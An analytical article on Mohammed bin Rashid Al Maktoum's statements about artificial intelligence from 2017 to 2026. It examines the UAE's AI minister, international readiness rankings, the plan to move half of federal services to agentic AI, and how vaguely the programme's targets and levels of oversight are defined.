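# Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum on artificial intelligence and government readiness, 2017 to 2026

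## Who Sheikh Mohammed is and how his statements on AI are made

Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum (born 1949) is the ruler of Dubai and the vice president and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates on the Arabian Peninsula. He has made public statements about artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2017, when he launched a national AI strategy and, three days later, appointed what the UAE calls the world's first minister for AI. Three ideas recur in his statements: readiness for AI, efficient government, and an economy that depends less on oil.

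Most of what Sheikh Mohammed says about AI comes in short posts on X (formerly Twitter) or in remarks that government press offices release after Cabinet meetings, so there are many announcements but little explanation. It also matters which office he is speaking from, because he can give orders in one but needs someone else's approval in another.

### What his offices let him decide

He took up all three offices within six weeks in early 2006, after the death of his brother Maktoum, who had held them. He is an absolute monarch in Dubai, but his power is more limited in the federal government (the national ministries and authorities, as distinct from the governments of the seven emirates). He leads the federal Cabinet as prime minister, but the president appoints the prime minister, and the Cabinet answers to the president and to the Federal Supreme Council, where the rulers of the emirates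 sit. Dubai's ruler holds the premiership by custom; the constitution does not require it. The vice presidency involves little day-to-day work, though he was acting president for a day in May 2022.

Sheikh Mohammed still has wide influence as chair of the Cabinet. In November 2026, he told every federal entity to connect its services to a new AI assistant, on timetables that the Cabinet approves, according to *محمد بن راشد* (2026), a report in the Dubai daily Al Bayan. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* reports that the Cabinet had approved an AI curriculum for all public and private schools two months earlier. That document is an official readout, a government's own account of what a leader said.

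The emirates also run their own AI policies. Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest, had already aimed to become the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). Dubai's plans now mostly come from Crown Prince Hamdan bin Mohammed, Sheikh Mohammed's son. In June 2026 the crown prince promised 100 AI assistants for 295,000 companies within two years, according to Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). In October he approved a target of attracting more than 1,000 specialised companies by 2030, which Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) reported from the opening of a Dubai AI festival. Sheikh Mohammed has final authority in Dubai, so these are in some sense his policies too, but they cover only one emirate and their numbers shouldn't be added to the federal ones.

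The largest AI programme of Sheikh Mohammed's premiership is the April 2026 plan to move half of federal services and operations to agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks by itself) within two years. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he attributes both the plan and its deadline to directives from the president, Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi. At a government retreat in May 2026, Sheikh Mohammed spoke of "our President's vision", according to the Dubai Media Office.

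Some of this is surely protocol. I would not be quick to dismiss it, though.

In 2017 Sheikh Mohammed presented his new Cabinet as his own choice, approved by the president at the time. In 2026 Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother and the head of his court, oversees the programme, which suggests that the president has a real stake in it. The stock phrases in the statements don't show how Sheikh Mohammed and the president divided the work of designing it.

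### The people who speak alongside him

- Omar Al Olama has been minister of state for AI since October 2017, when he was 27, and has also headed the Prime Minister's Office since 2023.
- Mohammad Al Gergawi, minister of Cabinet affairs since 2006, chairs the taskforce that carries out the agentic AI programme.
- Hamdan bin Mohammed, crown prince of Dubai, chairs the emirate's Executive Council and has been a federal deputy prime minister and defence minister since 2024.
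- Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president alongside Sheikh Mohammed since 2023, oversees the programme and chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development.

Statements by Al Olama, Al Gergawi and Crown Prince Hamdan are easily misattributed to Sheikh Mohammed. Al Olama told the United Nations in July 2026 that the world can avoid "tyrannical AI", according to *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026). Al Gergawi set out the programme's strategic framework at the May retreat, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad (2026). Hamdan's statements are the hardest to place because he sometimes speaks for Dubai and sometimes for the federal government. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) shows him in the federal role, two days after his father chaired a Cabinet meeting on the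 same programme.

Sheikh Mohammed is also easily confused with the president, Sheikh Mohamed, because their first names differ by one letter in English and are identical in Arabic.

### How a post announces a policy

On 19 October 2017 Sheikh Mohammed announced a reshuffle of the federal Cabinet in what the business magazine MEED described as "a series of tweets", and newspapers based their reports on them. He named the ministers in turn, usually with a line on what he expected of each. In announcing Al Olama's appointment, he said he wanted the UAE to become the world's "most prepared country" for AI. Other tweets tied the changes to UAE Centennial 2071, the national plan that ends in the country's hundredth year.

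Salama, in *Mohammad Bin Rashid reveals reshuffled UAE Cabinet*, briefly reports that the then president, Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, had approved the cabinet list, and that Sheikh Mohammed had consulted Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi. So the thread announced a decision that the country's leaders had already made. It created the post of AI minister, filled it and gave it a purpose, but the tweets that the newspapers reproduced did not give the minister a budget, a staff or any stated powers.

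By 2026 the routine was more elaborate. Sheikh Mohammed chairs a Cabinet meeting, often at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi, and posts about it in Arabic and English in the first person ("Today I chaired..."). The Dubai Media Office, the emirate's press office, then publishes a readout that combines his remarks as quotations and adds several pages of unsigned detail. Newspapers draw on the readout for their reports.

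His statements on AI draw on two kinds of government gathering. Retreats bring officials together on a single subject. The Agentic AI Retreat of 20 May 2026 drew more than 400 officials, two days after he announced it at Cabinet. The UAE Government Annual Meetings are broader, and he describes them as where the government reviews the past year and plans the next stage. For the 2026 meetings, scheduled for 8 to 10 November, he chose the theme of readiness and resilience, meaning in the economy, supplies and families, with AI as one item on the agenda. The 2017 reshuffle also followed a round of annual meetings, so a post that looks sudden may follow months of preparation.

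### Generative and agentic AI

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. It came into wide public use in late 2022, with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agentic AI often uses the same sort of model, but it takes a goal and works towards it in a series of steps. The system picks an action, such as looking up a record, filling in a form or sending a message, then reads the result and picks the next action, until it has finished or needs a person.

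If an application for a trade licence is missing a document, a generative system could draft a letter to tell the applicant. An agent could detect that the document is missing, send the letter, check the document when it arrives and issue the licence.

Descriptions of the UAE's programme differ on how closely people will supervise its AI systems. The National reported in April that agents would work with "limited supervision". *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026), from News On AIR, part of India's public broadcaster, describes "minimal human intervention". Sheikh Mohammed said in April that AI models can already run a series of actions "without human intervention". Yet according to Middle East AI News, a later project that brings AI into policymaking follows the principle "human leads, AI enables". The difference matters a lot when a visa is refused, though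 hardly at all for a routine renewal.

Where official English has "agentic AI", official Arabic has *الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد*, literally "assistant AI". Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) uses the English term in its coverage of a ministerial council meeting on 9 September 2026, and Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية من مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) uses the Arabic term for the same meeting. This may be no more than a translator's choice for a new term, but people who follow the programme in Arabic get a milder picture of it, because "assistant" suggests a system that helps someone rather than one that acts.

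### How far to trust the record

The record is good on what he announced and when, but much weaker on whether anything worked, because most of the texts come from the government whose performance they describe. The September 2026 readout, for instance, reports 92 per cent customer satisfaction with priority digital services and first place worldwide in AI adoption, without explaining how satisfaction was measured or who compiled the ranking.

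Readouts also make it hard to tell who is speaking. In the April 2026 readout, the aim of lower operating costs appears only in the unsigned part, so it is government policy but not a quotation from him. That part also includes a commitment to train staff in *generative* AI. A month later, he launched a programme to train 80,000 employees in *agentic* AI, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

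English wording needs care even inside quotation marks. In 2017 Salama had him saying that the new culture minister would "aptly continue" her predecessor's journey, while in The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces UAE Cabinet reshuffle* her experience would "complement" his career. That one is harmless. Others bear directly on AI:

- In September 2026 the official English readout had 32 "AI advisors" serving the Cabinet. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, called them "AI assistants".
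- In November 2026 he wrote in Arabic that he wanted the UAE government to be the fastest, the most efficient and the most ready for future technologies. The headline of The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) drops readiness, the oldest of his themes.
- In April 2026 his English post had performance "across government" depending on the adoption of AI. The longer readout is more pointed: ministers and directors general will themselves face assessment.

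The Arabic is usually the better guide, but since he also posts in English, some statements have two originals.

Long interviews with him about AI seem to be rare. His main statements reached the public as posts or released remarks, with no journalist to ask what a phrase meant or what would count as failure. Domestic newspapers seldom ask such questions. Al Bayan belongs to Dubai Media, the emirate's own media group, and the authorities in Dubai do not tolerate internal dissent. The National's report on the April plan is fairly typical. It quotes only Sheikh Mohammed, cites a Stanford report and a KPMG survey, both favourable to the UAE, and raises no doubt about the two-year deadline.

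### His main statements on AI, by date

- 16 October 2017: launches the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence.
- 19 October 2017: names Omar Al Olama minister of state for AI.
- 11 July 2020: swears in a Cabinet in which Al Olama's post also covers the digital economy and remote work.
- May 2025: announces AI as a subject at every stage of government schooling.
- 23 April 2026: announces the plan to move half of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years.
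- 12 May 2026: reviews the plan's progress and calls AI in government work a strategic priority, according to the Dubai Media Office.
- 18 May 2026: sets out each ministry's role, launches the training of 80,000 employees and declares that the journey to "UAE Government 4.0" has begun.
- 20 May 2026: attends the Agentic AI Retreat in Abu Dhabi.
- 2 September 2026: launches the Cabinet AI Advisor and a programme to train 22,000 teachers and educators in AI tools.
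- 25 November 2026: presents a personal government assistant, *ميره* (Mira), due in March 2027, and approves an agentic AI strategy and FedAI, a shared federal system for building and running such AI.

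## What he means by the "most prepared country" for AI

When Sheikh Mohammed said in October 2017 that he wanted the UAE to become the "world's most prepared country" for AI, he gave no deadline and no measure of preparedness, and he did not say what the country should be prepared to do. In his remarks in GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, the closest he comes to a purpose is quicker and more efficient government services.

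Omar Al Olama, the minister he appointed that day, tried to explain the phrase in his foreword to the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, which he headed with the sentence. Being the most prepared, he wrote, takes much more than passing laws in response to change, and means "proactively changing the world first". This stretches the meaning of "prepared" a long way, and his own slogan for the strategy, "from AI ready to AI leader", treats readiness as the stage before leadership. The document also states its goal for 2031 inconsistently, as being "one of the leading nations" in AI in the foreword and "the world leader" two pages later.

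Sheikh Mohammed came closer to a definition at a government retreat on AI in November 2024. He said the UAE would build its capacities by strengthening infrastructure, data preparedness and legislation, and by training the national workforce, according to Aletihad's *Mohammed bin Rashid* (2024). This list describes what a country has in place for AI rather than how much AI it uses.

Readiness in this sense differs from adoption, which is how much people and organisations use AI, and from the ability to build leading AI systems. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indices for building advanced AI, for infrastructure and for use. The United States, for example, has many of the companies that build the leading models, but it ranked only 21st for use in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3 per cent of working-age people using generative AI, according to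 Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The UAE ranked first with 70.1 per cent, a figure that a country can reach largely with tools from abroad. The strategy also recognised this difference, stating that the UAE would need a whole system of support to go from adopting AI to "building and exporting it".

"Most prepared" is also only a comparison, so the UAE could come first and still be unprepared. Bill Gates told Reuters in September 2026 that no government is ready for the changes AI will bring, according to the Oman Observer's *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI* (2026).

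### The minister, and the charge of publicity

The first part of readiness in Sheikh Mohammed's statements is institutional and consists of a strategy and a minister. Al Olama, the minister, called the job a new remit "without pre-existing boundaries and constraints", which gave him freedom but little to command. Under the strategy, his office is to broker partnerships, help other ministries use AI and train people.

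The office got firmer powers only in June 2026, when the UAE created a federal authority for AI and data that is led by Al Olama and reports directly to the Cabinet. The authority combines his AI office with the national data office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋成立人工智能与数据管理局，“90后”AI部长领导*. For most of Al Olama's time as minister, other bodies held responsibilities that a country preparing for AI would want in one place.

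Some people thought the appointment was silly. Al Olama describes one such reaction in his TIME essay *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024). Soon after he took office, a senior official from another government told him in a meeting that appointing a minister the age of the official's son to regulate a "hypothetical technology" proved that the UAE had "too much time and resources on its hands".

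Al Olama replies that the technology is no longer hypothetical, pointing to ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. He argues that governments can't wait for a catastrophe before they regulate. He notes that nuclear safety rules changed after Chernobyl, and that the language of air traffic control changed after two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife in 1977. He says an AI disaster could be far larger, and a law that takes effect years later would be too slow. He had made a similar argument earlier, telling Al-Monitor (2019) that the UAE did not need to "wait and be followers".

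This is a good answer to the charge that the post came too early, but a weaker one to the charge of publicity, because the essay names no law, service or programme that exists because of the office. The strategy also gives the critics some support. The first of its eight objectives is to build a reputation as an AI destination, with a brand called "UAI", although the strategy adds that this reputation depends on achieving the other seven. The National reported that an early edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, an international ranking, counted the appointment among the "strong signals" coming from the Gulf, followed by Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot.

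Publicity helps a country that needs to attract foreign engineers and companies. Even if the appointment was partly an advertisement, it could still have been sensible, provided that training, rules and infrastructure followed.

### Training people and attracting them

Sheikh Mohammed also announced a portfolio for advanced skills on the day of the 2017 reshuffle, because he expected AI to change the job market. His later statements on talent describe one approach for citizens and another that also includes foreigners.

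In May 2019 he honoured the first 94 participants in a course for UAE nationals that the national AI programme ran with Kellogg College, Oxford. They studied practical uses of AI and its ethics, and worked on a project about adopting AI in strategic sectors. According to Dubai Protocol's official account of the ceremony, *Mohammed bin Rashid honours first batch of Artificial Intelligence Programme* (2019), he told them that leading in advanced systems "requires the preparation of qualified national cadres".

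Eight months later he attended a retreat of 350 AI experts from government and business, and launched a programme to attract AI talent. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends AI Retreat, launches programme to attract AI talents* (2020) describes a plan for a "global laboratory" in the UAE where the best local and foreign specialists would work together. He called AI key to planning future governments.

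Neither account gives a target or a later result, such as how many graduates moved into AI work or how many specialists came. The programme he launched in May 2026 is much larger and is meant to train 80,000 federal employees. But 94 people who complete a project may learn very different things from 80,000 who take a course in using AI agents, so the total would be a poor measure of how skilled the workforce is.

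### AI lessons from kindergarten

His idea of readiness is most concrete in schools. In a post on 4 May 2025, he announced that the government had approved a curriculum to make AI a subject in government schools from kindergarten to grade 12, starting in the next academic year. He wrote that children should understand the technical side, including data and algorithms, as well as the ethics and risks. "Our responsibility is to equip our children for a time unlike ours," he added in the post, which Gulf Today published in English.

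The curriculum has seven areas of focus, including ethical awareness, and the youngest pupils are about four, according to The National's *In a world shaped by technology, schooling children in AI ethics* (2025). The newspaper saw the curriculum as a continuation of the moral education that schools introduced in 2018.

When the Cabinet extended the curriculum to all schools in September 2026, it also approved a way to share the material with education ministries in other countries. The Dubai Media Office reported that a pilot in public schools had "already shown positive results", but gave no figures and did not explain what the evaluators measured.

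The same Cabinet meeting reviewed a programme to train 22,000 teachers and educators. Sheikh Mohammed described it as training in how to use AI to support teaching, assessment, curriculum analysis and lesson planning, not in how to teach the new subject. He argued that teaching children with yesterday's methods deprives them of their future. Learning to plan lessons with a chatbot may well be worthwhile for history teachers, but it doesn't prepare them to explain to a class how an algorithm goes wrong.

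The benefits will also take a long time to arrive. A four-year-old who began in autumn 2025 will leave school in about 2039, eight years after the strategy's target date for the UAE to lead in AI. The curriculum therefore shows that the country is preparing, but it can't yet count as evidence that the country is prepared.

### An official measure of readiness

The government launched an AI Readiness Indicator at its annual meetings in November 2025, eight years after Sheikh Mohammed set the aim. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses UAE Government Annual Meetings 2025* (2025) lists it among other initiatives, next to a plan to identify 1,000 applications of AI. In his quoted remarks that day, he spoke about harmony and dedication among government teams and did not mention the indicator.

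The indicator measures how prepared each federal institution is to expand its use of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Talent, ecosystem surge push UAE into global AI elite*. It could help a minister see which agencies lack data or trained staff. It doesn't show whether the UAE is the world's most prepared country, because it compares the UAE's agencies only with each other.

Officials at the same meetings announced that federal entities had reached 97 per cent "utilisation" of AI tools. This adoption figure could mean that nearly every entity uses at least one AI tool or, far more impressively, that nearly every employee does.

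### From an aim to a first place

Between 2017 and 2026, his wording shifted from stating an aim to reporting a result. In 2017 he said "We want the UAE to become" the country most prepared for AI. By November 2024 he was describing the UAE as "securing a prominent position" at the forefront of AI, with a lead it now had to maintain and reinforce. In September 2026 he reported that the UAE ranked first in the world on indicators that included digital skills and AI adoption.

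His claim shifted from preparedness to adoption, although his statements together sound like steady progress towards the original goal. In 2017 he hoped the UAE would become the most prepared country for AI. When he returned to preparedness in the 2024 speech, he called the UAE only "one of the best prepared nations". The first place he claimed in 2026 was for adoption, on which the UAE does extremely well.

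The 2024 wording was the more careful, and it fits the outside evidence better.

### What the international rankings support

The Government AI Readiness Index is the closest match to his phrase. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compile it at the consultancy Oxford Insights to measure how well a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They score 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars. The United States, France and the United Kingdom lead the 2025 edition. The UAE is 19th, behind two other countries in its region, Saudi Arabia (15th) and Israel (16th).

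The pillar scores are more informative than the rank. Singapore, another small, rich state that set out early to lead in AI, is a fair comparison:

| Pillar (score out of 100) | UAE (19th) | Saudi Arabia (15th) | Singapore (7th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 73.00 | 92.00 | 85.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 73.77 | 62.93 | 74.46 |
| Governance | 72.50 | 93.21 | 78.30 |
| Public sector adoption | 97.27 | 88.62 | 92.50 |
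| Development and diffusion | 57.34 | 54.48 | 64.15 |
| Resilience | 43.15 | 57.39 | 76.42 |

The UAE's best result in this readiness index is for public sector adoption, where only Estonia scores higher. Singapore is ahead of the UAE on everything else. The UAE ranks fifth in the world for infrastructure. Surprisingly for the country with the first AI minister, it scores lower on policy capacity than Egypt and Serbia, which both score 100. Its weakest pillar is resilience, where it scores below the world average of 48. That pillar covers how a government handles the social, economic and environmental strains of widespread AI and how it watches for new risks to safety and security.

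A year earlier, the UAE ranked first in its region on the index and 12th of 188 countries, according to the text of *UAE government ranks 13th globally and first in MENA on AI readiness* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025), or 13th according to its headline. The drop to 19th does not show that the UAE became less prepared, because Oxford Insights changed both what the index measured and how. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, which suited the UAE better. Oxford Insights also had to replace the December 2025 version of the new edition a month later because it contained incorrect scores.

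Stanford University's comparison is more favorable to the UAE, placing it among the top five countries for "AI vibrancy", a composite of research activity, talent, infrastructure and deployment, according to Khaleej Times. This is good evidence that the UAE has an active AI sector, and it is relevant to the ambition to build AI as well as use it. It is weaker evidence of readiness, because a country can score well on such a composite for its research and investment even if its schools or regulators lag behind.

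Microsoft's AI adoption figures are the most favourable to the UAE, and are probably the basis for the "first" in Sheikh Mohammed's September 2026 statement. In the second quarter of 2026 the UAE reached 73.3 per cent, against 64.3 per cent in Singapore and 18.8 per cent worldwide, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. The UAE's lead over Singapore had grown to nine percentage points, from about three in the second half of 2025. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) also notes the wider lead.

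The percentage is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates it from anonymised data on the use of its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population, and acknowledges that the measure isn't perfect. Someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who works with one all day. The company also has an interest in the country. Iida and colleagues note its pledge to invest up to $8 billion there over four years. The nine-point lead still seems too large for these problems to explain, but it doesn't show whether the government could cope if the systems failed.

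"Highest adoption" therefore has solid support, and "one of the best prepared" is defensible. No ranking here supports "most prepared".

### Readiness and resilience

The theme Sheikh Mohammed chose for the November 2026 annual meetings, "readiness and resilience", stretched the word beyond technology to supplies, logistics and families.

War is the likely reason. *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce, an American software company, lost both of its data centres in the UAE on the first day of the 2026 Iran war. That September, Al Olama said that data centres were now "more important than bridges" and that the UAE would stop advertising their locations. The government had previously spent years publicising its AI infrastructure.

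It also changes what being prepared for AI would require. In 2017 the worry was missing out on a new technology. A state that runs its services on AI must also keep them running when someone attacks the data centers they depend on, which takes spare capacity elsewhere and staff who can do the work by hand. This readiness matters more as the federal government hands more of its work to AI agents.

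## How AI in government went from a tool to an "executive partner"

Sheikh Mohammed first presented AI in government largely as a way to cut paperwork. When he launched the national strategy in October 2017, he called AI "the new wave after the Smart Government", on which all services and future infrastructure would rely, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The government had already put its services online and then on mobile phones. AI would come next, making services faster and cheaper by cutting the remaining paperwork.

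The sequence makes sense, because an AI system needs digital records to work on. But AI won't necessarily repeat the earlier gains. An online form saves someone a trip to a counter, and the UAE has already made most of that saving. The remaining work is behind the counter, where someone reads the form, checks it against other records and decides.

The only basis for the claim that services become cheaper is a figure in the ministry's text, "50% potential savings by reducing paperwork and streamlining transactions", which appears in a passage that doesn't quote Sheikh Mohammed. The text gives no source for the figure and doesn't specify which costs would fall by half. The figure almost certainly doesn't cover all public spending, much of which goes on things like hospitals, pensions and roads. It more plausibly refers to the cost of handling paper transactions, which is far smaller.

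The same text promised that AI would free employees for creative work. If they keep their jobs, the government saves their time but still pays their salaries.

In July 2025 Sheikh Mohammed launched an AI system for tracking government performance that was projected to save more than 250,000 hours a year, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches Proactive Government Performance System*. That is about three hours a year for each of the 80,000 federal employees the government plans to train, or the work of roughly 125 full-time staff. The saving is useful but far less than half of the government's costs, so the 2017 argument is stronger on speed than on cost.

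### Earlier promises with two-year deadlines

In the April 2026 plan, as he has before, Sheikh Mohammed sets a target for a share of government, allows two years to meet it and holds officials accountable. In May 2013 he gave federal departments two years to offer their services on mobile phones, and said he would bid farewell to officials who missed the deadline.

A timeline in Khaleej Times (2017) records a "100%" transformation by 2015. The government's own count in May 2015 was 96.3 per cent of 337 everyday services, so the drive largely succeeded, but on a selected list.

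In July 2020 the government planned to close half of its service centres and turn them into digital platforms within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet ministers take their oath before Mohammed bin Rashid*. The government also planned to merge about half of the federal authorities with other bodies. It is unclear how many centres had closed by 2022. The official history of digital government that accompanied the April 2026 plan covers 20 years but does not mention the closures.

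Both earlier targets were also easier to check, because a service centre is either open or shut, while an AI agent's share of the work on an application can range from a tenth to all of it.

### From drafting laws to deciding

AI's role grew in three steps over about a year. In April 2025 the Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to link laws with court judgments and public service data, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments, though people would still make the law. The Financial Times reported in *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025) that the government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent.

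Two months later, Sheikh Mohammed announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. The system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies, where it would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. An advisory member presumably has no vote, though he didn't say so.

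On 23 April 2026 he wrote on X that "AI is no longer a tool", according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). He said it "analyses, decides, executes" and would become the government's "executive partner". The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* described the plan to run half of government services on AI as possibly the most ambitious overhaul of its kind in the world.

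His remarks that day describe two jobs for AI. The partner is there "to support decisions", which leaves the decisions to officials, but the plan as a whole is for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office. Officials have much more control when they read an agent's advice than when they learn afterwards what the agent did.

The assessment of ministers and directors general would cover their ability to adopt the change, their speed in applying the new standards and their mastery of AI tools. The English post also mentions "quality of implementation", which leaves some room for caution. But a minister who tests an agent properly and decides not to use it would probably score badly.

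### What the government built in 2026

The Cabinet approved two less noticed policies that the agents depend on the same day as the April announcement. One makes digital records the official source of core data. The other has agencies collect information once and share it securely, so that an agent can check an application against another ministry's records.

Sheikh Mohammed then renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, chaired by Mansour bin Zayed. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews policies and legislation before they reach the Cabinet and supervises projects that expand the use of AI. The same people therefore promote and oversee the programme.

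In May the Cabinet chose the first services to convert and told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its minister or head. These teams set their own targets and indicators, according to the Dubai Media Office, so ministers help set the standards they will be judged against. The training programme for 80,000 employees has five tracks, including one for people who will train others. The federal human resources authority (FAHR) says in *UAE Government announces strategic knowledge partnership with MBZUAI* (2026) that a partnership with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is meant to ensure "responsible deployment".

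The first four agents, launched on 20 May, were modest. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes what they do:

- The procurement agent supports purchasing teams and streamlines their work.
- The tax agent helps to verify data and review tax files.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the staff who deal with the public.
- The technical support agent helps technicians to fix faults in IT systems.

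None of these descriptions includes an agent that awards contracts or issues tax demands. That is a sensible way to start, but it falls far short of AI that "decides, executes".

In June the government gave 50 federal entities 90 days to build their own AI agents, according to Middle East AI News. The AI and Data Authority, created the same month, has to both promote and restrain AI, as the ministerial council does. It sets AI standards and makes sure federal entities comply. It also leads the national AI strategy and has to increase the digital economy's share of GDP, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

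By August the programme had moved beyond routine services to include a "strategic track", which brings AI into drafting policy and planning for the future. More than 100 officials attended the workshop that launched the track, according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), which carries a state news agency report. In September the ministerial council moved the whole project into implementation, after a first phase in which ministries surveyed their services, operations and tasks.

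The November measures were the most visible to the public. The government calls FedAI, the shared system for agents, "sovereign", meaning that it runs on government infrastructure. Its first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). The government will therefore control where its agents run but still rely on foreign suppliers.

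Sheikh Mohammed described the personal assistant Mira as a single interface on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor, according to Al Bayan. People would ask for a service in their own words and spend their time on their work instead of on government transactions. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services*, a page on the official portal, explains that such an assistant can find the right service, gather the available information, complete "permitted actions" and follow up.

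Mira is due in March 2027, about 13 months before the two-year deadline. Sky News Arabia's headline (2026) calls it the unified and *exclusive* platform for federal services. If that is literally true, people the assistant misunderstands may have no other way to get those services.

### Did AI take its seat in the Cabinet?

The Cabinet AI Advisor, launched on 2 September 2026, looks a lot like the advisory member Sheikh Mohammed promised for January. Its 32 specialised advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal and make recommendations. It serves the Cabinet and the renamed ministerial council, two of the bodies the National AI System was to join.

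But the Dubai Media Office presents the advisor as a new system and doesn't mention the earlier one. It also doesn't call the advisor a Cabinet member or say that the system extends to the boards of federal entities and government companies, which were a large part of the 2025 promise.

The September system probably delivers the core of that promise, eight months late and on a smaller scale. The National AI System could also have started in January without much publicity, with the advisor as its successor, but the announcements don't show which happened.

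The same day, the Cabinet took a step that may matter more, approving a system for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI, to keep work going and speed up decisions. The readout places this "within a governed framework" but doesn't specify which steps ministers must still take themselves. If the AI only prepares the text of decisions that ministers have already made, its work would be clerical, but issuing decisions between meetings would go far beyond that.

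### "Without human intervention" and "assistant" AI

In April the official language stressed the AI's independence. Emirates247's *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years* (2026), which reads like a close translation of Sheikh Mohammed's Arabic post, describes "self-executing" AI that can act "without human intervention". In November his Arabic post used the milder term "assistant AI". Someone who compared only those two posts might conclude that the government had retreated.

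Statements made between those dates suggest otherwise. On 4 May the official English still used the phrase "self-executing and self-leading artificial intelligence, known as Agentic AI", in the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector*. Two weeks later Sheikh Mohammed set the goal of being the best government in the world at adopting "Agentic AI assistant technologies", as quoted in The National's *UAE to train 80,000 government workers in agentic AI under high-tech drive* (2026). The Dubai Media Office translated what is evidently the same sentence without the word "assistant". The official English called the four systems launched on 20 May "agents", while Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) called them "assistants".

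The Arabic term seems to have changed in the first half of May, while the English term, the 50 per cent target and the deadline stayed the same. The word "assistant" doesn't rule out independence in Arabic usage, since Aletihad's Arabic edition used it in October in a report on systems that can make decisions by themselves.

This changes the terminology rather than the policy. The first agents' tasks are stronger evidence of caution, and that evidence already existed in May.

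### Half of what?

The wording of the target has changed several times since April:

| Date in 2026 | What half refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April, Sheikh Mohammed's quoted words | "sectors and services" | Dubai Media Office |
| 23 April, unsigned text | "sectors, services, and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| 18 May | "services and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| 10 August | "operations, services, and tasks" | Webindia123 |
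| 27 November | "sectors, services and processes" | Wamda |

These could be loose versions of one idea, but they would produce very different results. The federal government reported 1,633 digital services and more than 308 million digital transactions for 2025. If the target counts services, agents would have to run about 817 of them, including some that few people use.

If the target is measured in transactions, agents must handle about 154 million a year. The average service handles around 189,000, but use is rarely spread evenly. If the ten busiest services handled 15.4 million each, converting those ten would meet the target and leave more than 99 per cent of services unchanged.

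Counting sectors would be easier still, since one working agent in health might be enough to count the whole sector. Operations and tasks are the hardest to check from outside because the government hasn't published how many there are. The survey that ministries completed before September should provide that number.

None of these texts defines the unit or explains how much of a service an agent must perform for the service to count. The deadline is also unclear, because the portal's version says "by 2028", while two years from the announcement would be April 2028. The government could announce success in 2028 under one definition while missing the target badly under another.

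A published list of converted services would settle most of this, especially if it gave the share of cases that agents complete without staff.

### Errors, appeals and the pressure to adopt

Researchers raised doubts as soon as the lawmaking plan appeared in 2025. Vincent Straub of Oxford University told the Financial Times that AI models still made things up and were too unreliable to trust. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School saw the plan as an attempt to make AI a kind of "co-legislator".

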